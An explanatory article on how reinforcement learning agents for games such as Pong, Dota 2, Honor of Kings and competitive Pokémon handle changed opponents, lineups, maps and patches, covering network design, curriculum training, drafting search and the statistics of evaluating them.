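# How game-playing agents adapt to new lineups, rules and games without retraining from scratch

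## What can change in a game, and what counts as adapting

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in a game. Such programs play chess, Go and many video games better than the strongest humans. Most recent ones learned to play through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In a well-known match in March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the professional player Lee Sedol by four games to one.

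An agent usually trains in one fixed version of its game, but the games people play keep changing. Studios release patches (official updates to a game's rules, numbers or content), players pick different characters for each match, tournaments rotate their maps, and opponents invent new strategies. An agent adapts if it keeps or regains its strength after such a change without repeating all of its training. A "setting" is everything fixed before a match starts: the game, its rules and numbers, the map, and both sides' lineups (the characters or units each side brings).

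### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning treats a game as a cycle of states, actions and rewards. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In chess or Go the reward is usually 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The total reward over a match is the return. In games that hide part of the state, such as poker, the agent has to act on what it has observed.

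The function that maps those observations to a choice of action is the policy, written π. Many methods also learn a value estimate V(s), the return that the agent can expect from state s if it carries on with its current policy. One standard rule, which Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains in detail, moves each estimate a little toward the estimate for the state that came next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

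Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate, and γ a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. Suppose a position has an estimated value of 0.2, the next position has 0.6, there is no reward in between, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. The first estimate then rises to 0.24. Over many matches, these updates carry information about wins and losses from the final moves back to the opening. The agent also has to try actions that look inferior, since some will turn out better than expected. Under one simple rule, it takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

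Most interesting games have far too many states for a table with an entry for each, so a neural network computes the policy, the values or both. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For a state that never came up in practice, the network generalises from patterns it learned in other states. Agents couldn't play large games without this generalisation, but it also causes problems when the setting changes, because training corrects the network only on states that come up in practice.

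In a two-player game, an agent can train through self-play, against current or earlier copies of itself. Its opponents then get stronger as it does, but they are not necessarily varied. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that the opponents an agent trains against determine which opponents it learns to handle.

### How a strong Pong agent fails

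In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other side misses. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents can learn to place their own paddle by watching the opponent's. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because following the opponent's paddle works.

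Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, removed the cue by altering the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball flies toward the agent. The ball, the agent's paddle and the aim of the game stayed the same. Scores in Pong are point differences, from −21 at worst to 21 at best. An agent trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy in small steps, fell from 18 to −15. One trained with DQN, which learns a value for each action, fell from 19 to −15. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The exception, trained with IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. Blüml and colleagues conjecture that IMPALA's smoother updates and its way of gathering experience on many machines may help.

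Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the PPO agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, so inspecting the network would not have revealed the fault.

The same researchers compared agents with about 130 people across 15 Atari games, including Pong, each with one modification. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored higher on the modified version in 13 of the games. The agents scored lower on most of the modified versions, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score on ten. The comparison shows that agents can fail on modified games that are not simply harder, but it gives little indication of how common such failures are, because the researchers picked modifications on which most agents did badly.

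Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence on that point in *JAXtari*, a rebuilt collection of Atari-style games whose rules researchers can edit directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and ran them on the collection's ready-made modifications. Performance dropped on most of these, including some that only simplified the game or changed its graphics. Modifications don't always lower performance, though. In the earlier experiments, a DQN agent roughly quadrupled its score in the shooting game StarGunner when it played a version where the flying enemies didn't move.

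### Kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What it alters for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A rival adopts an early attack | How the match unfolds after each action, within the same setting |
| Lineup | A side brings different characters | The starting state and the abilities in play |
| Map | Walls or resources move | The layout, usually with the same controls and rules |
| Rule numbers | A weapon's damage falls from 50 to 40 | The results of familiar actions, or the reward |
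| New content | A patch adds a character | Possibly observations and actions for which the network has no input or output |
| Whole game | The agent moves from Pong to chess | Goal, rules, controls and appearance |

These categories overlap in practice. Luo and colleagues note that a new game mode within one title can change rewards, opponents and rules together. The order of the table is also not a reliable scale of difficulty. In Pong, only the opponent changed. In Space Invaders, moving the player's protective shields three pixels to the right, a shift many people would not notice, cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475 and the PPO agent's from 1,406 to 1,158.

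Some modifications also change what counts as good play. If a bonus becomes a penalty, an agent that keeps collecting it still has the skill to move but is pursuing the old goal. Delfosse and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for changes in appearance, game dynamics and reward.

### Whether the agent can observe the change

A draft, in which the sides choose their lineups, is normally visible before the match begins, so the agent can receive both lineups as input. Other changes stay hidden. Lux AI Season 3, a programming contest, varies some of its rule parameters from game to game without revealing them. Studios publish some changes in patch notes, but a policy that reads only the screen cannot use these unless the new numbers appear on the screen or a developer adds them to the input.

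A toy problem in *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) shows why an agent can need to know which version of a game it is playing. The game has two buttons and two versions that look identical on screen. In version 0 only button 1 earns a point, and in version 1 only button 0 does. If the versions are equally likely, an agent that gets no information about the version averages half a point per press, however long it trains, while an agent that gets the version number earns a full point every time.

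If an agent gets ten presses in the same version, it can work out the version by remembering its first press and the resulting reward, then get the other nine right. It averages 9.5 points because the first press is a guess. An agent that receives the version number averages 10, and one with neither the version number nor memory averages 5.

### A distribution of settings

To say how good an agent is across many settings, one has to say how often each setting occurs. Write c for a setting and p(c) for its probability. If R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in setting c, against some specified opponents, then its expected return over the whole distribution is

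J(π) = Σ p(c) R(π, c),

with the sum running over all settings. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this construction, under the name of a contextual Markov decision process, to describe both training and testing. In its version c can change the rewards, the dynamics and the starting state, but the set of available actions stays the same. New characters with new abilities, and whole new games, can fall outside it.

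The choice of p(c) can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent wins 80% of matches on a popular map and 30% on a rare one, while another wins 60% on both. If nine in ten matches take place on the popular map, the first agent wins 75% overall, more than the second. If matches are split evenly between the maps, it wins 55%, less than the second.

A test of adaptation keeps some settings out of training. In a standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of 16 games with program-generated levels, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full range of levels. Held-out settings can still closely resemble the training ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. An agent that has practised on dry and very wet tracks should cope with a damp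 one. Ice is outside its training distribution, so success on damp tracks is weak evidence that the agent can handle ice.

Mathematically, one can treat a fixed opponent as part of the game's dynamics and sample opponents along with settings. But an opponent who studies the agent and changes strategy in response is no longer drawn from a fixed distribution, so an average over past opponents can be badly misleading.

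### Where adaptation takes place

Suppose that rain makes the racing track slippery. An agent can respond through its input, its memory, its weights or its planning.

If the car has a sensor for grip, its reading c can be an input to the policy, which then computes π(a | s, c) instead of π(a | s). The network learns during training what to do at each level of grip, so it doesn't need retraining when it rains. The simplest method is to append c to the other observations. Another uses a second network that takes c as input and produces some of the first network's weights. Biedenkapp cautions that appending c does not work equally well with every learning algorithm. This approach also requires someone to have identified in advance what could change and supplied a number for it.

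Without a sensor, the agent can still detect that the car slides in the first bend. A policy with memory takes the history of observations, actions and rewards as its input, so the same weights can produce cautious braking after a skid and late braking after a clean corner. This is called in-context adaptation. The agent drives worse in the first few bends, before it has adapted, and it loses what it learned when its memory is cleared.

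Fine-tuning continues training on the wet track and changes the network's weights. It can produce lasting changes in behaviour that the old network could not achieve with any amount of memory. But it needs many more races, and the agent may then drive worse on a dry track.

An agent that plans has a model of the game, a program that predicts the result of each action. It tries out sequences of actions in the model before choosing one. The model can come from the written rules, or the agent can learn it from experience. If a racing track becomes wet, the same search finds earlier braking points without any new practice, once the model has the right grip. But if the planner relies on a learned value estimate to judge positions, that estimate may still reflect a dry track.

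Real agents combine these. Reusing a training method does not by itself count as adaptation. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, handled more than 150 tasks with a single training configuration, but as Luo and colleagues stress, it learned a separate model and policy for each. This is an achievement in the design of learning algorithms, but it does not show what any one of those policies could do on another task.

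### Measures of adaptation

The most direct measure is the zero-shot win rate, the share of matches an agent wins in held-out settings without further learning. Researchers often report it alongside the generalisation gap, which is the result in training settings minus the result in held-out ones. A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent adapts well, because an agent that plays at random everywhere has a gap of zero, and a mediocre one may too if the test settings happen to be easier.

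If the agent is allowed to keep learning after the change, we can study its learning curve, which plots win rate against the number of matches played in the new setting. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists the usual summaries of this curve. Jumpstart is the agent's initial advantage over an agent without earlier training. Time to threshold is the experience needed to reach a chosen level, and asymptotic performance is the level at which the curve flattens. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds the ratio between the final levels reached with and without earlier training.

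These can disagree. Take two invented agents that meet a new map, improve in a straight line for 1,000 matches and then stay level:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate at once | 60% | 45% |
| Win rate after 1,000 matches | 64% | 75% |
| Matches needed to reach 60% | 0 | 500 |
| Wins in the first 1,000 matches | 620 | 600 |

Agent A has the better zero-shot win rate and Agent B the better final one. B plays better than A from about the 580th match, but it takes about 1,180 matches for B's total wins to catch up with A's. A is therefore the better choice for a weekend tournament on a surprise map, and B for a whole season on it.

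Comparing an agent's experience with training from scratch requires deciding whether to count its earlier training. Suppose a fresh network takes 5,000 matches to reach 60% on the new map and B takes 500. If B's earlier training took 20,000 matches, its total for one new map is 20,500. The curriculum survey calls it weak transfer when the comparison leaves out the earlier training, and strong transfer when the comparison includes it. If every new map took the same number of matches, B would need fewer in total than training from scratch from the fifth new map onward.

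Loss of old skill is an agent's win rate in the old setting before further training minus its win rate there afterwards. The loss matters more when the old setting will return, as when maps come back into rotation, than when it is gone for good, as may happen when a patch changes a game's numbers.

Unlike these averages, exploitability measures how much a best response, the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent strategy, can win against the agent. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 0.25 points per round. Every opponent averages zero profit against a player who picks all three equally often. Yet the rock-heavy player earns more than that player does against people who favour scissors. In large games no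 one can compute the best response exactly, so researchers search for strong counter-strategies, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

Researchers often report competitive results as Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss, and change more when the result is unexpected. Only the difference between ratings matters. On the usual scale, a player rated 100 points higher than its opponent is expected to win about 64% of games, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 91%.

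An agent can have a good rating and still have a serious weakness, because the rating reflects only the opponents it played. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that topped the public one-on-one ladder in ten consecutive weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games, and 70% of the games against players rated 100 or higher. This is strong evidence of skill against the ladder's players over that period, but it doesn't rule out that an opponent who studied the agent for a specific flaw could beat it often.

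## Training one policy to play many lineups

The most direct way to prepare an agent for many lineups is to train one network on matches whose characters vary. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in multiplayer online battle arena games (MOBAs), such as Dota 2 and Honor of Kings. In these games, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and the teams pick their heroes in a draft.

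The number of possible matches grows quickly with the hero pool. If no hero appears twice, there are C(n, 10) ways to choose ten heroes from a pool of n, and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to divide them between the two sides. For 17 heroes this gives

C(17, 10) × C(10, 5) = 19,448 × 252 = 4,900,896

pairings of two teams. For 40 heroes the same calculation gives 213,610,453,056, or about 2.1 × 10^11.

No agent can practise every pairing of lineups from a 40-hero pool. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent whose training ended in 2019, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of matches, according to OpenAI (2019). At 45 minutes each, that is roughly half a billion matches, enough to play every pairing from a 17-hero pool about 100 times. That many matches would cover at most one in 400 of the pairings from a 40-hero pool. An agent for the larger pool will therefore face mostly pairings it has never played,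 and it depends on what it learned about each hero in other matches.

### How the network receives a lineup

OpenAI Five read data from the game engine instead of the screen. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists about 16,000 values that the agent received at every step. Most describe individual units, such as heroes, buildings and the minor fighters called creeps. Every unit has the same basic entries, such as position, health, attack damage, movement speed and unit type. Heroes have further entries for their level and each ability.

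Some entries are names, which a network cannot multiply or add, so it converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The network then processes every hero's abilities with the same small set of weights and pools the results into one vector of fixed length. A common form of pooling keeps the largest value at each position. If two heroes produce the vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), the pooled vector is (0.7, 0.9), whichever hero comes first. The network therefore doesn't have to learn each ordering of the same five heroes separately.

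Pooling loses track of which values belong to which unit, and the agent still has to choose whom to attack. Tencent's agent for Honor of Kings, the subject of *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used attention for this. The network computes a query vector q from its summary of the match so far and compares it with a vector kᵢ for each unit. In the usual form of attention, the probability of choosing unit i as the target is

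p(i) = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ).

A unit whose vector points in a similar direction to the query gets a high probability. The calculation is the same for any set of units, so a new lineup doesn't need a new output.

Both agents build an action from several choices: what to do, whom to target, and details such as direction. In Tencent's network, "use the first skill" is the same output for every hero, although this skill might be an attack for one hero and a heal for another. The network needs information about which hero it is controlling to use that output well. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one per hero, and gave each copy its hero's embedding as an extra input.

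A mask removes currently unavailable actions, such as an ability that is still recharging. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.5 to moving, 0.3 to attacking and 0.2 to an ability that is recharging. The mask sets the last to zero and rescales the others to 0.625 and 0.375. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn by trial and error which actions the game will reject. In OpenAI Five's two matches against the professional team OG, such masks left an average of 8.1 kinds of action at each step, out of a maximum of 30.

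### What carries over to a new hero

Suppose a network receives only the identity of each hero, as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that hero's place. Its first layer computes y = Wx, where x is this list and W is a table of weights. The 1 selects one column of W, so each hero has its own column. The training update for a weight is proportional to its input. A hero who never appears in training always has an input of 0, so matches with other heroes don't update its column. When this hero first appears, the network uses a column of essentially arbitrary weights.

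Shared attributes avoid part of this problem. If the inputs include attack range and damage, the network applies the same weights to these numbers for every hero. An agent that has learned to keep its distance from heroes with long range and high damage may do the same against a new hero with similar attributes. Attributes also help after a patch. If a hero's damage falls from 50 to 40, the agent receives the new number, whereas the hero's identity label stays the same.

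But this only works for properties that the attributes cover. For each ability, OpenAI Five received the name, the level, the recharge time and whether the hero could use it, with no description of what the ability did. A completely new spell would therefore have an unfamiliar name, and the name of a familiar spell would be misleading if its effect changed. OpenAI dropped the hero Lich from its pool after a patch changed his abilities significantly.

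Neither OpenAI nor Tencent reported how their agents played a hero absent from training, so the argument here is based on how such networks compute and learn. Benchmarks such as Honor of Kings Arena and VGC-Bench, covered in a later section, directly test agents on unfamiliar characters and teams.

### Larger hero pools in OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues measured how much a larger hero pool slows training. They trained separate agents on pools of different sizes, drawing five random heroes for each side in every match, and compared the agents by TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Early in training, the agent with 80 heroes improved about 20% more slowly than the one with 17.

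This is a small slowdown for almost five times as many heroes, but the experiment measured the speed of early training, not the final strength. Berner and colleagues noted that the slowdown could get worse later. They also ran all test matches with the smallest pool, which had five heroes. That made the comparison between agents fair, but the ratings don't measure how well the 80-hero agent played the other 75.

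OpenAI had less success adding heroes to its main agent. In the months after August 2018, it spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes. The added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April 2019. OpenAI did not investigate why. The possible causes it suggested included that the network was too small and that a new hero may be hard to learn when the other players have already mastered theirs. The second explanation would help reconcile the two results, since the agent in the 80-hero experiment learned all its heroes from scratch at the same time. OpenAI Five later beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 with a pool of 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

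### Curriculum self-play learning

Tencent tried to make a large pool manageable with curriculum self-play learning, which starts training on a few fixed lineups and introduces random ones only at the end.

For a pool of 40 heroes, the researchers made four groups of ten and split each group into two teams that were about equally strong, according to win rates from human matches. They trained a separate network, called a teacher, on each of the four pairings through self-play. Each teacher had a much easier task than the final agent because its ten heroes and their allies never changed. Each had 9 million weights, about half as many as the final network.

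The next phase is distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate all four teachers. The student plays the matches itself, always with one of the fixed pairings, and the corresponding teacher supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each action. Letting the student play means that it also gets guidance in the bad positions that its own mistakes lead to. The quantity that training reduces is

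L = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ H(πᵢ(sₜ), π(sₜ)) + Σₖ (Vᵢᵏ(sₜ) − Vᵏ(sₜ))² ].

Here πᵢ is the policy of teacher i, π is the student's policy, and E is an average over matches that the student plays. The last term compares their value estimates, of which each network has five, for rewards related to gathering resources, kills, damage, destroying buildings and winning. H is the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a),

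which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's probabilities p. If a teacher attacks with probability 0.8 and retreats with probability 0.2, a student that chooses evenly between them has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. Matching the teacher lowers it to 0.50. After distillation, the student's rating was slightly below its teachers'.

Finally, the student returns to reinforcement learning through self-play, now with random lineups from the whole pool. Tencent compared the complete method with training on random lineups from the beginning, using the same 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs:

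| Pool | Method | Teachers | Distillation | Random lineups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heroes | Random from the start | none | none | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 heroes | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 heroes | Random from the start | none | none | over 480 hours | over 480 hours |
| 40 heroes | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

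With 20 heroes, the curriculum cut training time by a quarter. With 40, the agent that trained on random lineups from the start had still not levelled off after 480 hours. It was rated 400 Elo points below an agent specialised in only ten heroes, which corresponds to winning about 9% of games against it. This is much worse than OpenAI's 80-hero experiment would suggest, and it supports the warning that early training speed is a poor guide to later progress.

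The times are also some evidence that the network learned things that hold across lineups. Doubling the pool from 20 to 40 heroes multiplies the number of pairings by about 4,600, but the final phase took only six times as long.

In another comparison with equal time and computing power, the 40-hero agent had a higher rating with the curriculum than without it. Researchers call this kind of test, which removes one component to measure its contribution, an ablation. This one removed the whole curriculum, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixed lineups and how much from distillation. Other ablations found that the agent also benefited from dividing the value estimate into five parts and from letting that estimate use hidden information about the opponent during training.

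Between February and April 2020, the agent played 42 matches against professional teams and won 40. Tencent encouraged the professionals to pick their best heroes and vary their strategies. In the first five days of May, it let players at about the game's highest rank play against the agent, which won 97.7% of 642,047 matches. Because there are so many possible pairings, many of these matches probably involved lineups the agent had never practised, but *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* does not report separate results for familiar and unfamiliar lineups. All 40 heroes had appeared in training, and the experiments used one series of game versions, so the results don't show how well the agent would handle new heroes or patches.

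Tencent soon expanded the pool to 95 heroes. *Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used 30 million self-play matches from the expanded agent. Hero win rates in these matches ranged from 26.4% to 81.9%, compared with 41.4% to 55.4% in matches between strong human players, so the choice of heroes mattered far more in the agent's matches. The researchers suggest that self-play between similar policies exaggerates the differences between heroes. The agent may also have learned some heroes much better than others.

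### Choosing a lineup by search

To draft well, an agent needs to judge lineups before the match. A win-rate predictor estimates each side's chance of winning from the two teams' heroes. A search method then looks for picks that lead to a favourable estimate, taking into account how the opponent might respond.

OpenAI Five's network already learned to predict the winner of a match in progress. In the first few frames, matches differ mainly in their heroes, so Berner and colleagues used the prediction at that point to score the lineups. They computed it for all 4,900,896 pairings and applied minimax, which assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply. For example, if hero A gives a 60% chance of winning after a weak reply but 48% after the best one, and hero B gives at least 53% after any reply, minimax picks B.

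In the first match against OG, the agent's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first pick. These estimates reflect how the agent itself plays. For example, it gave Earthshaker a low value because it had trouble with the geometry of one of that hero's abilities, though a good human player might use the hero much more effectively.

Minimax is impractical for a pool of around 100 heroes. Chen and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising drafts more often than poor ones. Their program, JueWuDraft, starts from the picks already made and repeatedly explores possible continuations. In a common version of this search, each step follows the pick a with the highest value of

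Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier explorations through pick a, and P is a neural network's initial estimate of how promising the pick is. N(s) counts visits to the current position, and N(s, a) counts how many of those visits continued with a. The second term is large for promising picks that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the term's weight. When the search reaches a new position, a network estimates its value, or the win-rate predictor does so if the draft is complete. The search then updates the averages along the path it took.

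JueWuDraft also handles multi-match series in which a team may use each hero only once. It adds up the predicted results of the current and later matches, so it can save a strong hero for a later match where it will be more useful.

JueWuDraft's lineups had an average predicted win rate of 67.9% in single matches against those of a program that always picked the available hero with the highest win rate. That figure came from a predictor trained on the agent's matches, and a predictor trained on human matches gave 60.0%. Against DraftArtist, an earlier tree-search program without these trained networks, the figures were 54.8% and 52.5%. Chen and colleagues did not play out these matches. They scored the lineups with the same predictor that had guided the search, so any team that the predictor overrated would have improved JueWuDraft's result.

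*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) examined how serious this problem is, using a predictor trained on 1.94 million drafts from Heroes of the Storm, a MOBA with 90 heroes at the time. In 63% of the teams that tree search chose, at least one trio of heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with 5% of human teams. On 260,539 other matches, however, the predictor was no less accurate for rare teams than for common ones.

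It did overestimate the teams that it predicted would gain the most from combining particular heroes. Among human teams, the top tenth by this measure won about 1.45 percentage points less often than predicted. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If ten teams are equally strong and each estimate contains some random error, the team with the highest estimate is usually one whose error raised its estimate. This happens even when there is plenty of data on every team.

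To measure how much the predictor's errors hurt the search, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game in which they knew every team's true strength. Replacing the predictor with the true values improved the search by 1.6 points. Forbidding picks that created a rare trio worsened it by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most settings, so keeping to familiar teams did more harm than the predictor's errors. Retraining the network that proposes picks under the same restriction reduced the drop to 1.1 points.

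*Drafting for the Players* (Segan, Pysher and Lipson, 2026), a follow-up study, found a larger weakness in drafting for people. It compared drafting programs by how well players later performed on the heroes each program had assigned them. Search with a predictor that considered only heroes showed no detectable advantage over a program that looked one pick ahead, and it put 18.5% of players on heroes they had never played. With each player's history added to both the predictor and the network that proposes picks, search did 2.2 points better per player than a one-step program with the same kind of information. Taking the network's top proposal without searching during the draft worked about as well. The players had chosen those heroes themselves in the later matches, so this measure is not a win rate.

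Drafting is simpler for an agent that picks its own heroes. If its predictor learns from the agent's own matches, as OpenAI Five's did, the predictor's estimates already reflect how well the agent plays each hero.

### What a patch does to the predictor

JueWuDraft's predictor receives only the index numbers of the ten heroes. If a patch halves a hero's damage, the index number stays the same, and so does the predicted win rate until someone retrains the predictor on new matches. If those matches come from self-play, the agent has to adjust to the patch first, or the predictor will learn how strong each hero is when played by an agent that still acts as if the old rules applied. OpenAI kept training OpenAI Five through several patches with a set of techniques it called surgery, which a later section explains.

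*Drafting for the Players* tests its model on a patch that came out after the model was finished. The hero-only predictor correctly predicted the winner in 57.19% of 72,474 matches from spring 2026. With the same weights, it was right in 57.22% of 84,658 matches from the new patch that autumn, so its accuracy did not fall. Both figures are low because most of what decides a match happens after the draft.

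The test was easier than it may seem because the predictor also uses statistics, such as each hero's win rate, that the researchers recomputed after every game update. They also left out 7,341 matches with the patch's new hero, Xal'atath, because the model covered only the 90 older heroes.

Over longer periods, the changes add up. On a set of 60,500 matches, a current predictor was right 56.84% of the time and a year-old one 55.62%, so the old one's advantage over a coin flip was 18% smaller. The old predictor had plenty of data on all 90 heroes, so the gap came from changes in the strength of familiar heroes and matchups. Patches caused much of this change. Win rates a year apart had a correlation of 0.91 for heroes that no patch had altered and 0.79 for heroes that patches had altered at least twice, where 1 would mean that the heroes' relative strengths had not changed.

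Older data also made the drafts worse. When a separate model evaluated the lineups, a search program with current data scored 53.3% against a version with year-old data.

Segan and colleagues also tested how often the predictor needs retraining. They replayed 36 updates spanning 2.8 years and compared several schedules with retraining after every update. A predictor that was never updated lost an average of 1.00 percentage point of accuracy. Recomputing the statistics without retraining reduced the loss to 0.64 points. Retraining after every third update, with fresh statistics in between, reduced it to 0.02 points, and retraining after every sixth reduced it to 0.06. The game had the same 90 heroes throughout those years, so the replay does not measure the effect of adding a new one.

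## Tests on teams, maps and opponents left out of training

Tencent's full-game agent practised with every hero it later played. Testing how an agent copes with an unfamiliar hero requires keeping some heroes out of training. Wei, Chen and colleagues did this in *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), with a one-against-one version of the game. Each side controls one of 20 heroes, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 matchups.

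### One hero matchup and the other 399

The agent trained with PPO on just one matchup, playing the hero Diaochan against another Diaochan controlled by the game's built-in program. The game's designers wrote that program's rules separately for each hero, aiming for the level of a human player in the third-lowest of eight ranks. After training, the agent won about 90% of its matches against this opponent.

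The researchers then changed the hero on one side at a time and ran 98 matches per matchup. The agent's win rate fell sharply both when it still controlled Diaochan but faced a different hero and when it controlled a different hero against Diaochan.

The agent's failure when its own hero changes is easier to explain, because the same skill button does something different for each hero. When only the opponent changes, the agent's controls work as before, but the inputs that describe the opposing hero hardly varied during training, so the network had little chance to learn their effect. Some inputs, such as the phases of the hero Luna's normal attack, matter for only one hero and may never have been active in matches between two Diaochans.

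Training on more matchups helped. Wei and colleagues trained one agent on five matchups and also distilled five single-matchup agents into one network. Both methods did better than the original agent across the 20 test matchups, by similar amounts. But those 20 included the five training matchups, so some of the best results, such as a win rate near 100% against the hero Buzhihuowu, came from matchups the agents had practised.

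The agent's win rate stayed at zero for two heroes, Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner, whether it controlled them or played against them. An agent that loses all 98 matches probably has a true win rate below 3%.

These zeros don't prove that nothing carried over, because some heroes may be very hard for Diaochan to beat, or the built-in program may play them unusually well. Training an agent directly on each matchup would provide a comparison. If that agent could beat Peiqinhu 80% of the time, the zero would be a failure of transfer, but if it also lost every match, the problem would be the matchup itself. Zeros and near-perfect scores also hide differences between methods, so Wei and colleagues supplied opponents of several strengths for future tests.

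The researchers also repeated the single-matchup experiment with five training heroes. Agents trained with Luna or Buzhihuowu coped better with new opponents, and the one trained with Buzhihuowu was the best at controlling other heroes. Results for one hero are therefore a poor estimate of how well single-matchup training transfers in general.

### Training on 1, 4, 16 or 64 Pokémon teams

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training teams over a much wider range. They used the official tournament format of Pokémon, in which each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four after seeing the opponent's six, and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose commands simultaneously. They can see the opposing team's moves, items and abilities but not its exact statistics. Each creature has so many options that the researchers estimate there are about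 10^139 possible teams.

Like the MOBA agents, the Pokémon agents convert moves, items and abilities into embeddings. They use attention to combine information about all 12 creatures, and every creature has the same list of 107 possible actions.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing training opponents. In self-play, the agent plays its current self. In fictitious play, it draws opponents evenly from its past versions. Double oracle also draws from past versions, but in proportions set by an equilibrium calculated from their scores against each other, which favours the versions that are hardest to beat. Each method started either from random weights or from a network trained to imitate human players in over 700,000 recorded battles. The agents that started from imitation were generally stronger.

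For each number of teams, the researchers ran the training five times with different teams. Within each run, the larger sets of teams included the smaller ones. The best method was self-play after imitation for 1, 4 and 64 teams, and double oracle after imitation for 16. The researchers took the agents trained with the best method for each number of teams and played 1,000 games between each pair, split equally over the five runs.

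They did this under two conditions. The first measured specialist strength, with both sides using the one team that all four agents had practised with. The second measured breadth, with both sides drawing their teams from 72 that the researchers had set aside. The table gives the win rate of the agent trained on more teams.

| Agents compared | On the shared team | On the 72 unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
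| 4 teams against 1 | 30.1% | 59.5% |
| 16 teams against 1 | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| 64 teams against 1 | 30.2% | 66.9% |
| 16 teams against 4 | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| 64 teams against 4 | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| 64 teams against 16 | 35.6% | 56.4% |

On the shared team, the agent with more training teams lost every comparison. On unseen teams it won every one.

### How much of this could be luck

If an agent's true win rate is p, the standard error of its result over n independent games is

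√(p(1 − p) / n).

If two equal agents play 100 games, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors, so an agent could win anywhere from roughly 40 to 60 games without being better or worse than its opponent. With 1,000 games, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the range narrows to about 47% to 53%.

An earlier round of the Pokémon experiment used training sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, only four unseen teams, and 100 games per pair of agents. On the shared team, the 1-team agent beat the 30-team agent 92 to 8. On the unseen teams, the 30-team agent beat the 1-team agent 67 to 33. Both margins are too large to attribute to chance. The 30-team agent also lost to the 10-team agent 45 to 55 on the unseen teams, but this is weak evidence that extra teams stop helping after about ten, because two equally strong agents would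 produce a result at least that lopsided in more than a third of such tests. In the newer experiment, the agent with the largest training set came out ahead on unseen teams, and all the results in the table lie outside the range expected for equally strong agents.

The formula accounts only for chance variation between games, not for differences between the five training runs. If the win rate for a given pair of agents varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of five runs would have a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many games the researchers played. The advantage of 64 teams over 1 would still be clear with an error that large, but the 54.7% win rate for 16 teams against 4 might only reflect chance differences between runs.

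### Specialist strength and breadth

The loss of specialist strength and the gain in breadth are about equally large. On the usual Elo scale, the 64-team agent is 145 points weaker than the 1-team agent on the shared team and 122 points stronger on unseen ones. Which agent is better overall depends on the distribution of settings. If a fraction q of matches used the shared team on both sides and the rest used unseen teams, the 64-team agent's expected win rate against the 1-team agent would be

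0.302q + 0.669(1 − q).

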